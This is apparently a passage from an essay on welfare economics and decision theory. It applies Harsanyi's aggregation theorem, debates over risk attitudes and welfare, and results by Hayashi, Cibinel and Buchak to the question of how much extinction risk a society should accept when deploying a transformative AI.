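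We could just as well hold that the citizens' present lives are equally valuable and set everyone's S to 1. A citizen with cutoff δᵢ then has G = 1/(1 − δᵢ), which gives 1.538, 1.052 and 1.019. The total of G is 3.609 and the total of S is 3, so

social cutoff = 1 − 3/3.609 = 16.9%.

Or we could count everyone's gain from a successful AI equally and set G − S to 1. Now G = 1/δᵢ, which gives 2.86, 20.4 and 52.6, a total of 75.9. The total gain is 3, so

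social cutoff = 3/75.9 = 4.0%.

The last figure is so low because the most cautious citizen gains very little from AI relative to what they already have. Scaling up their utility until that small gain counts as much as anyone else's also makes their present life count 28 times as much as the boldest citizen's. Setting S to 1 instead makes all the citizens' deaths equally bad, but the boldest citizen's gain then counts 28 times as much as the most cautious citizen's.

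Jones's formula provides a fourth possible scale. With present consumption set to 1, a little extra consumption today adds the same amount of utility for every value of γ, so we can measure the three citizens' utilities in units of present consumption and add them up. For the three citizens, S is 349.5, 325 and 316.7, and G is 538.1, 341.7 and 322.7, which makes the social cutoff 17.6%. The table compares the four scales and shows each citizen's share of the total stakes. The last column applies the same weights to a second AI that also halves mortality.

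| What counts equally | Share, γ = 1.01 | Share, γ = 2 | Share, γ = 3 | Social cutoff | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good outcome (G) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 13.9% | 38% |
| The status quo (S) | 43% | 29% | 28% | 16.9% | 41% |
| The gain (G − S) | 4% | 27% | 69% | 4.0% | 29% |
| Extra consumption today | 45% | 28% | 27% | 17.6% | 42% |

The citizens' preferences are the same in every row, and every row satisfies all of the theorem's premises. The theorem implies that the answer is an average weighted by stakes, but the choice of scale changes the result by a factor of more than four. Less natural scales could produce any figure between 1.9% and 35%. A majority vote would give 4.9%, the middle citizen's cutoff.

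The scale matters less when the citizens' cutoffs are closer together. For the second AI, their cutoffs are closer, at 57.2%, 29.0% and 26.5%, and the highest social cutoff in the last column is only about one and a half times the lowest. If everyone had the same cutoff, the scale would make no difference, which is why Jones didn't need one.

The scales disagree most over a singularity. If each scale keeps the weights it gave for the first AI, the social cutoff for a singularity without lower mortality is 28% when gains count equally, and between 78% and 83% on the other three scales. Most of this gap comes from the boldest citizen, whose utility has an upper bound far above its present level. A citizen with exactly logarithmic utility would have no upper bound. As the promised consumption grew, that citizen's stake would grow without limit while everyone else's levelled off, and any fixed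 positive weight on it would push the social cutoff towards 100%. One such person could therefore lead the whole society to accept deployment, even though no one can veto it. Jones finds a cutoff of 100% "unappealing" even when everyone has the same logarithmic utility, and takes this as a reason to use values of γ above 1. In a society whose members differ, every member would need a γ above 1 to avoid that cutoff.

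As with the two AIs in the previous section, the weights have to stay the same across decisions, which counts against two of the four scales as general rules. Setting G or G − S to 1 for each new AI would change the weights every time and make society's choices inconsistent. Scales based on present life or present consumption avoid this problem because neither depends on which AI is being considered.

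The consumption scale has a different drawback. It gives richer people more weight, which doesn't show up in the example because the three citizens are equally rich. Suppose two people with γ = 2 live on $20,000 and $80,000 a year and have cutoffs of 10% and 2.4%. If they have the same utility function and equal weights, the social cutoff is 6.1%. The consumption scale makes an extra dollar count the same whoever receives it. The richer person then needs sixteen times the weight of the poorer one, because an extra dollar adds only one-sixteenth as much to their utility. This lowers the social cutoff to 2.8%, close to what the richer person wants. It is a separate question whether any of these scales measures how well people's lives go, or whether γ reflects only a taste for risk.

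### Can one representative person stand in for a society?

Most of the economics of AI risk avoids the problem of scales by modelling one person. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, for example, a planner maximises the utility of a representative individual whose consumption grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI (AI that can do all economically valuable work) and by 5 to 40% with it. In one scenario, as in Jones's second model, the risk is a single chance of immediate extinction. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the March 2025 version of the paper gives a tolerable risk of 45% for γ = 1 and about 0.001% for γ = 2. In another scenario, extinction is certain but comes later, and the person with γ = 2 accepts the AI only if humanity has at least 379 years left.

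*The Economics of p(doom)* presents γ = 2 as the realistic case. But the risk it finds tolerable in that case, 0.001%, is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same γ, mostly because it assumes a much better status quo. Both models need a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The published results for both γ = 1 and γ = 2 imply that the paper's representative individual starts at about 47,000 times that level. For γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, or nearly $2 billion for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, whereas Jones's evidence suggests $250,000. Such a person is already so close to the upper bound on utility that AI can offer them almost nothing. If the same person starts at 7 times the level instead, which matches Jones's estimate of the value of life, the tolerable risk rises from 0.001% to 7.8%. The 0.001% figure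 is therefore weak evidence about how much risk people with γ = 2 would accept. The paper was revised in April 2026, and its abstract now calls present safety efforts "insufficient" rather than "vastly insufficient".

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it is unclear how risk aversion aggregates across a population. They argue on evolutionary grounds that people should be more averse to risks that everyone shares than to equal risks that strike individuals separately. They also note that the decision may be made by a few leaders of AI companies alone, whose business careers suggest below-average risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner therefore suggest interpreting γ = 1 as a planner who gives in, at least partly, to pressure for development. This is a poor guide to what society should accept, though it may be a good prediction of what will happen. Harsanyi's sum counts a company's founder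 as one person among billions, and having the power to decide does not increase anyone's stake.

Averaging γ doesn't give the right representative person either. The three citizens have an average γ of almost exactly 2, and a society of people with that γ would have a cutoff of 4.9%. With equal stakes, the social cutoff for the actual three is higher, at 13.9%, because the cutoff falls steeply as γ rises from 1 and much more slowly after that. In Jones's model, a representative person would need a γ of about 1.35 to reproduce the 13.9% cutoff, and about 2.2 to reproduce the 4.0% cutoff that results from counting gains equally. Choosing a representative person therefore involves the same choice of scale, but makes that choice less visible.

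### People who lose even if AI goes well

A model with a single person also cannot represent the people whom a successful AI would harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that there could be many such people even if the AI pursues human welfare, because the AI would have to apply one measure of welfare to people whose values differ.

The social cutoff formula applies unchanged to these people. The translator whose trade AI would destroy has a cutoff of 1 − 0.65/0.60, or about −8%. If the translator joins the three citizens with an equal stake, the social cutoff falls from 13.9% to (35 + 4.9 + 1.9 − 8.3)/4, or 8.4%. At a risk of 5%, this society would deploy the AI over the translator's objection. With six such translators and the three citizens, the social cutoff is below zero, and society should refuse the AI at any level of risk.

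Harsanyi's theorem adds up what people will actually get, so compensation for the losers affects the cutoff only if they receive it. The theorem does not require such compensation. Suppose a tax lowers G from 1 to 0.99 for each of the three citizens, and the proceeds raise the translator's G by a quarter. The translator's cutoff becomes 13%, and the social cutoff rises from 8.4% to 13.1%. But the cutoff of the most cautious citizen, who already had little to gain, falls from 1.9% to 0.9%. A tax twice as high would leave that citizen worse off with a safe AI than without it.

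*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) studies similar transfers in a model where AI displaces households that cannot fully insure themselves in financial markets. If such a household has a veto, it may block AI development that would benefit society as a whole. Transfers waste some of the money, and the household gains little from them when AI has a moderate effect on output. If output rises enormously, even very wasteful transfers would leave the household much richer than before. Compensation is therefore most realistic in the scenarios with the greatest gains, provided that somebody makes the transfers.

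How far to go with these policies again depends on the weights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares such policies by their effects on inequality and deliberately takes no position on how much inequality is acceptable. A society that wants a single cutoff can't stay neutral, because it has to decide how much the translator's loss counts against a shareholder's gain before it can add the two.

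## Do the utilities being summed measure welfare or taste for risk?

The social cutoff comes from adding up people's utilities. Harsanyi took this total to be the amount of welfare in a society, meaning how well its members' lives go, and regarded his theorem as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that a vNM utility function describes choices between lotteries, which may depend on a person's taste for risk as well as on how good the outcomes are for them. John Weymark, also an economist, developed the objection in 1991. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the philosopher John Broome calls it "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism.

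### Other functions for the same preferences

The person who assigns 0 to catastrophe, 0.65 to the status quo and 1 to the good outcome ranks the options in the same order if we cube the expected utility of each. Deployment at a 20% risk still beats the status quo, by 0.51 to 0.27, and deployment at a 40% risk still loses to it, by 0.22 to 0.27. Mongin and Pivato stress that U³, exp U and any other increasing function of U represent the person's preferences just as well as U does. The original scale is special only because it lets us calculate the value of a lottery by averaging the values of its outcomes, and the vNM axioms don't imply that welfare has this property.

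The spacing between outcomes does change. The status quo lies 65% of the way from catastrophe to the good outcome on the original scale, and 27% of the way on the cubed one. Spacing matters to a utilitarian, who has to compare the size of one person's gain with that of another's loss. Someone who prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing has a vNM function on which the first $500 adds more utility than the second. According to Mongin and Pivato, this inequality only restates the choice and is no further evidence that the first $500 does the person more good.

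Suppose the cubed numbers measure welfare. Each person's vNM utility is then the cube root of their welfare, so the sum in the theorem is a sum of cube roots. Raising someone's welfare from 1 to 8 counts as much as raising someone else's from 8 to 27, although the first gain is 7 units and the second is 19. A society that maximises this sum is prioritarian, meaning it gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. The theorem still holds for this society, although the society is not utilitarian.

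### Two people with equal welfare

Suppose we could measure welfare directly and found that two people, Clara and David, have the same welfare in every outcome: 0 in the catastrophe, 65 in the status quo and 100 in the good outcome. Clara cares only about her expected welfare, so her cutoff is 35%. David dislikes risks to his welfare and would accept a risk of at most 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1, his vNM utility for the status quo is therefore 0.90, while Clara's is 0.65. With equal stakes, their social cutoff is 22.5%.

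Suppose Elena replaces David. Her welfare is 90 in the status quo and 100 in the good outcome. Like Clara, she cares only about expected welfare, so her cutoff is 10% and her vNM utilities are the same as David's. The social cutoff therefore stays at 22.5%, even though a successful AI would bring David 35 units of welfare and Elena only 10. Applying the formula to David amounts to assuming that he has as little to gain as Elena.

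David's taste for risk also affects decisions that involve no risk. Suppose society can give the good outcome for certain to either Clara or David, while the other keeps the status quo. Welfare rises by 35 units in both cases, but the sum of utilities rises by 0.35 if Clara benefits and by 0.10 if David does. If society could save only one of them from certain death, it would save David, because his present life counts for 0.90 and hers for 0.65. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, considers attitudes to risk intuitively irrelevant to choices like these. Changing the scale of David's utility can remove the bias from one of these two choices but not both, so even knowing that he and Clara have equal welfare does not settle which scale from the previous section to use.

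### Harsanyi's reply and Broome's defence

Greaves quotes the exchange between Sen and Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen wrote in 1976 that vNM numbers, which he called V-values, are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but there is "no obligation to talk about V-values only" when the subject is welfare. Harsanyi answered in 1977 that if society should choose policies by adding up vNM utilities, then refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi's position but admits that Harsanyi had failed to grasp Sen's point. Harsanyi is right about the cutoff, since society adds the same numbers whatever it calls them, but his reply gives no reason to think that David and Elena are equally well off.

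Broome offers a fuller defence. He named the claim that vNM utility measures welfare "Bernoulli's hypothesis", after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare instead of their expected wealth. If the hypothesis is true, a rational person may be averse to risks with money, because extra money brings less and less welfare, but is always neutral towards risks with welfare itself.

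In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes that the sizes of gains and losses in welfare get their meaning from how people weigh them against each other in decisions under risk. Clara is indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 65% chance of the good outcome and a 35% chance of death, so in her choices, losing her present life counts 65/35, or about 1.9, times as much as gaining the good outcome. In David's choices it counts nine times as much. Harsanyi's theorem adds some support, because the numbers that balance one person's possible gains against their possible losses are also the ones society uses to balance gains to one person against losses to another.

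On this view the description of David was mistaken, because nobody can have Clara's welfare in every outcome and a lower cutoff than hers. David's cutoff of 10% means that he has nine times as much welfare to lose as to gain, so society should count his caution in full, just as it counts Elena's contentment.

People seem able to compare differences in welfare without thinking about lotteries, which is a difficulty for Broome. Someone might judge that a pay rise would improve their life exactly as much as a pay cut would worsen it, and still turn down a gamble with an even chance of each. Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that this person has misjudged their own welfare or is choosing irrationally, and neither seems obvious. In a dialogue Sen wrote to illustrate the dispute, the character who represents him says that his welfare numbers come from introspection and that nobody should expect to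 infer them from his behaviour.

Greaves suspects that the argument is mostly about words. Before decision theory, people could say which of two lives had more well-being, but they had never quite settled what would make one improvement twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was proposing one way to make a vague word precise, not confusing vNM utility with some other well-defined quantity. Greaves calls the objection to this a "semantic storm in a teacup". However "well-being" is defined, society would still have to decide whether David's dislike of gambling should affect his claim to a benefit that carries no risk.

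### What the critics have shown

Mongin and Pivato distinguish two claims that they think the fiercest critics conflate. The logical claim is that the vNM axioms do not imply that U measures welfare. The factual claim is that U does not measure welfare, which needs a separate argument. Mongin and Pivato accept the logical claim, but point out that economists have since found several sets of additional axioms that exclude U³, exp U and the other alternatives. Excluding these alternatives makes U cardinal, that is, it makes the relative sizes of differences in U meaningful.

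The most direct such axiom requires that any lottery be as good for a person as getting its expected welfare for certain. Welfare must then be a vNM utility function, provided it varies smoothly and agrees with the person's preferences among riskless outcomes. But this axiom rules David out by assumption, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks he is possible.

Mongin and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have studied a less direct route. Suppose society ranks outcomes by total welfare whenever there is no risk. Under Harsanyi's premises, it must also rank them by the weighted sum of vNM utilities. If each person's welfare can vary freely, the two sums rank outcomes the same way only if each person's weighted utility equals their welfare multiplied by a number that is the same for everyone, plus a constant. So someone who is a utilitarian about riskless choices and accepts all of Harsanyi's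 premises must also accept Bernoulli's hypothesis.

The argument also works in reverse. Total welfare is the same whether Clara or David receives the good outcome, but the sum of utilities is higher if Clara does. If people like David exist, society cannot both rank riskless outcomes by total welfare and satisfy Harsanyi's premises. The additional axioms therefore don't establish that vNM utility measures welfare, though they show what a utilitarian must give up to deny it.

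### Separating welfare from attitude to risk

Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (*Economic Theory*, September 2026) treats vNM utility as a mixture of welfare and attitude to risk in welfare, and tries to recover each from a person's choices. Choices alone are not enough to separate them. A person who turns down a fair bet may get less welfare from each extra dollar than from the last, or may dislike risking their welfare, or both. They may even get more welfare from each extra dollar than from the last, but dislike risk strongly enough to turn down the bet anyway.

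Dietrich narrows the possibilities with two assumptions. The first is that a person has the same attitude to risk at every level of welfare. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good for them as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4. The matching assumption about money is implausible, since people worry less about a $10,000 gamble when they are rich. Dietrich can explain this, because $10,000 makes less difference to the welfare of a rich person. Utility then has the form

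U = (e^(ρW) − 1)/ρ,

where W is welfare and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the attitude to risk. A negative ρ means that the person dislikes risks with their welfare. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes U = W, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis. The second assumption is that welfare has no upper or lower limit. This fixes the value of ρ, and a convention about the zero and the unit then fixes W.

On Dietrich's measure, welfare is the logarithm of consumption for anyone with a constant risk-aversion coefficient γ, whatever γ is. Two people in the first table of cutoffs live on $50,000 a year, could double it, and regard life on $500 as no better than death. The one with γ = 1 has a cutoff of 13%, and the one with γ = 2 has a cutoff of 0.5%. Both have a welfare of ln(100), or 4.6, in the status quo and ln(200), or 5.3, in the good outcome, so the whole gap between their cutoffs comes from the second person's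 dislike of risk. That person's utility has an upper bound, but their welfare would keep rising as they grew richer. The bound reflects their unwillingness to risk much for those gains.

This result depends heavily on the second assumption. If we allow for a ceiling on welfare, the choices of the person with γ = 2 fit any value of ρ from −1 to 0. At −1 the gap comes entirely from caution, and at 0 it comes entirely from welfare. We cannot tell from people's choices between lotteries whether there is a limit to how good a human life can be.

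### What society should do about David's caution

Dietrich also restates Harsanyi's theorem in terms of how much social welfare each lottery provides, rather than how society ranks lotteries. This version adds the condition that society is neutral to risk in social welfare, so a lottery is worth exactly its expected social welfare. If the available outcomes are varied enough, this condition and Harsanyi's premises can all hold only if social welfare is a sum of vNM utilities. Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi tacitly assumed a risk-neutral society and so overruled its members' attitudes to risk. But the added condition doesn't change what society chooses. Taking the exponential of each lottery's sum gives a measure of social welfare that is not risk-neutral, as Dietrich notes, but ranks all lotteries in the same order. The criticism therefore applies to calling the sum "social welfare" and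 doesn't change the social cutoff.

A utilitarian who wants to keep taste for risk out of the calculation could maximise expected total welfare. David then counts the same as Clara, and the social cutoff is 35%. The drawback is that a society made up entirely of people like David would deploy the AI at a risk of 30%, although none of its members would accept more than 10%.

Dietrich's own proposal, risk-impartial utilitarianism, ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and gives society the average of its members' attitudes to risk. David's caution then makes society more careful with gambles but has no effect on who receives a benefit that is certain. If the good outcome gives each person one unit of welfare, Clara's ρ is 0 and David's is about −2.9, so the average is about −1.5. Applying this average to their total welfare, 1.3 in the status quo and 2 in the good outcome, gives a social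 cutoff of 10%.

That is also David's own cutoff, and the social cutoff is even lower in larger societies. With two people like Clara and two like David, the average attitude is the same but the total welfare at stake is twice as large, so the social cutoff falls to 1.9%. At a risk of 5%, all four would want to deploy the AI but society would refuse, so the proposal violates the Pareto principle. With ten people of each kind, the cutoff is about one in 200 million. When a danger threatens everyone at once, this form of risk-impartial utilitarianism forbids almost any risk in a large enough society, even if its members are only slightly cautious on average. Applying the average attitude to average welfare would avoid this and give a cutoff of about 20% for any equal mix of the two kinds.

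Anyone who keeps all of Harsanyi's premises has to let David's caution lower the social cutoff and also affect who gets help when there is no risk. Cibinel considers this second effect a serious difficulty for theories that respect people's attitudes to risk, and proves that the conflict with welfare is general. Dietrich mentions that Cibinel has more recently defended a theory that accepts the effect, called the risk priority view.

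## Can a society be as cautious as its members?

Under Harsanyi's premises, a society can end up accepting more risk when everyone in it becomes more cautious. As David's case showed, adding up vNM utilities lets people's attitudes to risk affect who gets what, and this side effect can outweigh their added caution.

Suppose two people live on 1 and 9 units of consumption. A new AI would either give them 5 units each or kill them both, which counts as 0 utility. If each person's utility equals their consumption x, neither is averse to risk. With equal weights, the status quo is worth 1 + 9 = 10 to society and the good outcome is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so the social cutoff is 1 − 10/10 = 0. If both people are instead risk-averse, with utility √x, the status quo is worth √1 + √9 = 4 and the good outcome is worth 2√5 ≈ 4.47, so the social cutoff rises to 1 − 4/(2√5) ≈ 10.6%.

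| Utility | Poorer person's cutoff | Richer person's cutoff | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 80% | −80% | 0% |
| √x | 55% | −34% | 10.6% |

The poorer person's cutoff falls. The richer person would lose even from a safe AI, so their cutoff is negative, but it rises because the drop from 9 units to 5 now matters less to them compared with dying. The two people's stakes are equal, so the social cutoff is the unweighted average of their cutoffs.

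If both people start with 4 units, there is no inequality to remove, and greater risk aversion lowers the social cutoff from 20% to 10.6%, as expected. But greater risk aversion also makes society more averse to inequality. The unequal status quo is as good as 5 units each when utility is x, but only as good as 4 units each when utility is √x, so an AI that shares consumption equally becomes a much bigger improvement. If the AI instead took the two people from 4 units each to 1 and 9, aversion to risk and aversion to inequality would both count against it, and the cutoff would fall from 20% to zero.

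### Hayashi's theorem

A different choice of weights doesn't solve the problem. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, asks under what conditions a society becomes more risk-averse whenever all its members do. Here, David is more risk-averse than Clara if they rank all certain outcomes the same way and Clara prefers a lottery to a certain outcome whenever David does. For people who obey the vNM axioms, this means that David's utility is a concave function of Clara's, such as its square root.

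Hayashi assumes that society and all its members obey the vNM axioms, and that each person cares only about their own consumption. If society also satisfies ex ante Pareto and becomes more risk-averse whenever all its members do, it must rank lotteries exactly as one member does. That member stays the same however much people's attitudes to risk change, as long as nobody changes how they rank riskless outcomes. If those rankings were different, society could follow a different member.

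The proof starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum and shows that society's ranking of riskless outcomes cannot depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Let X and Y be two versions of the society in which the members have different attitudes to risk, but each member ranks riskless outcomes the same way in both. For any such X and Y, there is a version Z in which every member is less risk-averse than in either. Society must then be more risk-averse in both X and Y than in Z. By definition, this is possible only if society ranks riskless outcomes the same way in all three.

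A weighted sum that includes two or more people cannot meet this condition. Suppose two people have equal weights. If each person's utility from consuming x units is x, society is indifferent between giving them 1 and 9 units and giving them 5 each, but if it is √x, society prefers 5 each. Changing the weights doesn't help, because society trades one person's consumption for the other's at a constant rate when utility is x and at a varying rate when it is √x. The two rankings of riskless outcomes can agree only if a single person has a positive weight, and it must be the same person in every version.

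Hayashi uses the weaker version of ex ante Pareto, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another. Strict Pareto would give everyone a positive weight, which excludes the dictator too, so no rule would satisfy all the requirements.

The society with utility √x accepts a 5% risk because it dislikes inequality, so calling it bold is arguably misleading. Hayashi's definition is consistent with this, since it does not compare the risk aversion of two societies that rank riskless outcomes differently. Even so, a government that learned from a survey that the public had become more cautious about everything would not know whether to raise or lower its limit on AI risk, unless it also knew how the AI would change the distribution of consumption.

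Hayashi describes two ways to avoid the dictator but doesn't choose between them. Society can let people's attitudes to risk influence how it judges riskless outcomes, as economists already do when they design taxes using utilities that reflect those attitudes. Or it can stop treating these attitudes as a "matter of taste" for which each person is responsible, which would weaken the case for ex ante Pareto. Hayashi also suspects that expected utility theory is part of the problem, because requiring society to obey it ties society's aversion to risk to its aversion to inequality.

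### The conflict without expected utility

Cibinel shows that the tie holds even without that requirement. Imagine two patients with a moderate illness, each with a welfare of 0. One medicine will completely cure one patient, chosen by a fair coin flip, raising their welfare to 10, and leave the other ill. A second medicine will certainly give both patients a partial recovery, at a welfare of 5.

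If both patients like risk, they prefer the medicine whose result depends on the coin, and by ex ante Pareto society should prefer it too. That makes sense only if at least one of its two possible results, (10, 0) and (0, 10), is better than (5, 5). The two results differ only in who recovers, so they are equally good, and both must be better than (5, 5). If both patients dislike risk, (5, 5) is better than either by the same argument. The ranking of the outcomes therefore depends on the patients' attitudes to risk, even though their welfare in each outcome is the same in both cases.

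Cibinel takes this as evidence against welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on people's welfare. He proves that welfarism conflicts with four other assumptions taken together:

- More than one attitude to risks with one's own welfare is reasonable.
- Society satisfies ex ante Pareto.
- An option cannot be better than another unless its result is better in at least one state of the world, and it is better if its result is better in every state.
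- When everyone has the same attitude to risk, it does not matter who faces which prospect.

The proof does not require the patients or society to obey the independence axiom. It does assume that welfare can be measured and compared separately from choices under risk, a position Sen and Weymark took against Harsanyi. It also assumes welfarism, the assumption Cibinel is inclined to drop.

Cibinel's other theorem concerns a society that satisfies ex ante Pareto and the dominance condition, and whose members have reasonable but differing attitudes to risk. Such a society cannot both ignore those attitudes when it hands out certain benefits and accept welfarism, which treats two outcomes as equally good whenever everyone's welfare is the same in both. One rule that badly violates welfarism judges outcomes solely by whether everyone preferred the policy that led to them. If everyone wanted to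 deploy an AI despite a 2% risk that it would kill them all, and it did, this rule would rank their deaths above the status quo in which they all lived. Cibinel rejects the rule because it gives no weight to how well off people are, but he does not say which other theory should replace welfarism.

### The conflict without inequality

The patients have competing interests, so one might still blame the problem on inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, which *Economics and Philosophy* published two years later, find a version that concerns only how well off one person is. They use three principles:

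- **Pareto:** a person is at least as well off with one lottery as with another exactly when the first gives them at least as much expected utility.
- **Irrelevance of risk attitudes:** two people who rank certain outcomes in the same way are equally well off in the same certain outcome, even if one is more cautious.
- **Statewise dominance:** a person who is at least as well off as another in every state of the world is at least as well off overall.

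Clara and David illustrate the contradiction. They rank the status quo, the good outcome and catastrophe the same way, so by the irrelevance principle they are equally well off in each. By statewise dominance, they are also equally well off if society deploys the AI at a 10% risk. David's cutoff is 10%, so deployment is exactly as good for him as the status quo. It must then be exactly as good as the status quo for Clara too. But her cutoff is 35%, so she is better off with deployment.

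Fleurbaey and Zuber think statewise dominance is the worst principle to give up. Suppose we measure people's welfare by the certain income they would accept in place of their lottery. A person with utility √x and an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000 would accept 22,500. A risk-neutral person with an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000 would accept 23,000. The measure ranks the cautious person as worse off, although they will have more money whatever happens. A government that used it might plan an education programme to make the next generation less risk-averse, even if the cost left that generation poorer in every state of the world. The government would want to cancel the programme once it learned which state had occurred, and it could have predicted this from the start.

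Fleurbaey and Zuber consider it reasonable to give up either of the other two principles. Without Pareto, society could evaluate everyone's lotteries with one standard utility function, ignoring differences in attitude to risk. If it used Clara's, it would treat David as accepting a 35% risk of death. They admit that such treatment can be disrespectful. Without the irrelevance principle, society could count risk aversion as a burden, so David would be considered worse off than Clara even in the same certain outcome.

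Cibinel gives an example against the second option. Suppose we care only about the welfare of someone who is in pain. We should hope to learn that they are in less pain, and their attitude to risk should make no difference. But if risk aversion is a burden in itself, a bold person in more pain can be just as well off as a cautious person in less pain.

One version of the puzzle for whole societies applies the Pareto principle only to lotteries in which everyone is equally well off in each state. An AI that will either benefit everyone equally or kill everyone is such a lottery. The contradiction therefore arises even if society need not follow unanimous preferences for gambles that create winners and losers, which is where critics most often reject ex ante Pareto.

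### Weighting bad outcomes beyond their probability

David's caution so far appears in the shape of his utility function. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a different account, in which a person can have Clara's utilities and still be more cautious than she is. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the formula. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting outcome k or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of the lottery is

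u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here r is the person's risk function, which runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives improvements over the worst outcome less weight than their probability, and Buchak calls such a person risk-avoidant.

In the deployment gamble, the formula reduces to r(1 − δ) × G. For someone with Clara's utilities of 0.65 and 1 but r(p) = p², deployment is worth (1 − δ)², and the cutoff is 1 − √0.65, or 19%. Buchak suggests that caring about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. This corresponds to r(½) = 1/6, and a power function through this point gives a cutoff of about 15%.

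A society that adds up its members' risk-weighted utilities avoids Hayashi's result. Consider again the two people with 1 and 9 units whose utility equals their consumption. If both adopt r(p) = p², the social value of every certain outcome stays the same, because r affects only lotteries. Society therefore does not become more averse to inequality, and its cutoff stays at zero instead of rising to 10.6%. If both people start with 4 units, the cutoff drops from 20% to 10.6%. In general, such a society satisfies ex ante Pareto, has no dictator, and becomes more risk-averse when all its members do.

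This requires giving up statewise dominance. Nissan-Rozen (2020), in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, gives an example with two equally likely states. The table shows each person's welfare.

| State | Distribution A: first person | Distribution A: second person | Distribution B: first person | Distribution B: second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

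The first person goes by expected welfare and prefers A, by 3.5 to 3.4. The second has r(p) = p², values A at 2.7 and B at 1.9 + ¼ × 3 = 2.65, and so also prefers A. But B has the higher total in both states and divides it equally. Society must either overrule both people by choosing B or choose A, which is certain to turn out worse by almost any standard of justice.

Three principles conflict here: ex ante Pareto, the freedom to weight outcomes differently from their probabilities, and the principle that a distribution is better if it always brings a larger and more equally divided total. Nissan-Rozen does not say which one to reject. If welfare is measured in years of life, rejecting the freedom to weight outcomes has the odd result that fifty more years for certain are no better than an even chance of a hundred years or death tomorrow. Someone who rejects ex ante Pareto but still follows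 unanimous preferences about certain outcomes has to explain why uncertainty makes the difference, when nearly everything governments distribute has uncertain effects. One can also defend the principle about larger and more equal totals by saying that the group has reasons that none of its members has individually, but this means rejecting the Pareto principle even for certain outcomes.

Even people with the same attitude to risk can face this conflict. Mogensen describes two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, whose prizes depend on which of 100 lottery tickets comes up.

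| Ticket | Gamble E: Afryea | Gamble E: Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea | Gamble F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1m | $0 | $1m | $0 |
| 90–99 | $5m | $1m | $1m | $5m |
| 100 | $0 | $1m | $1m | $0 |

Both are risk-avoidant and prefer F. If the three prizes bring 0, 1 and 1.5 units of welfare and r(p) = p², Afryea values E at 0.985 and F at 1, and Beom-seok values E at 0.012 and F at 0.015. Yet on every ticket, E and F give the same prizes and differ only in who gets which. If that difference doesn't matter, E and F turn out equally well whichever ticket is drawn. If E then gave both people an extra 0.001 units of welfare on every ticket, E would be certain to turn out better than F, but both people would still prefer F.

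Simon Blessenohl presented a dilemma of this kind in 2020. He assumed that people may reasonably have different attitudes to risk and that outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Society must then sometimes choose between an option that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. According to Cibinel, Blessenohl briefly considers avoiding the dilemma by rejecting welfarism. Cibinel developed that reply in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), basing choices on the complaints people could make about them.

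### Respect for risk attitudes and human extinction

These conflicts matter for extinction because Buchak believes we owe other people a cautious choice. If we know someone's attitude to risk, we should use it when choosing for them. If we don't, we should assume the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude, so that they cannot reasonably complain that we took too much risk on their behalf. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak applies this to future generations, whose attitudes we cannot know, and concludes that climate policy should give extra weight to its worse possible consequences.

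The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found that the same idea might favour human extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction*, he considers people who want to maximise total welfare over the whole future. He averages the risk functions of everyone affected, giving more weight to the more cautious, and applies the result to total welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's survival has an even chance of producing a total welfare of 100 or −50, while extinction produces 0. Survival has an expected total of 25, but at Buchak's limit of r(½) = 1/6 its risk-weighted value is −50 + 150/6 = −25, so extinction is better. Pettigrew also finds extinction better in a simplified model with probabilities and values he considers reasonable. He is agnostic about whether to accept this conclusion or reject the moral theory behind it.

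Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes lowers the acceptable risk of extinction only if extinction is one of them. Extinction is the worst outcome in the deployment gamble, because the only other possibilities are the status quo and something better. If survival could also lead to a future full of suffering, a cautious society might accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid that future.

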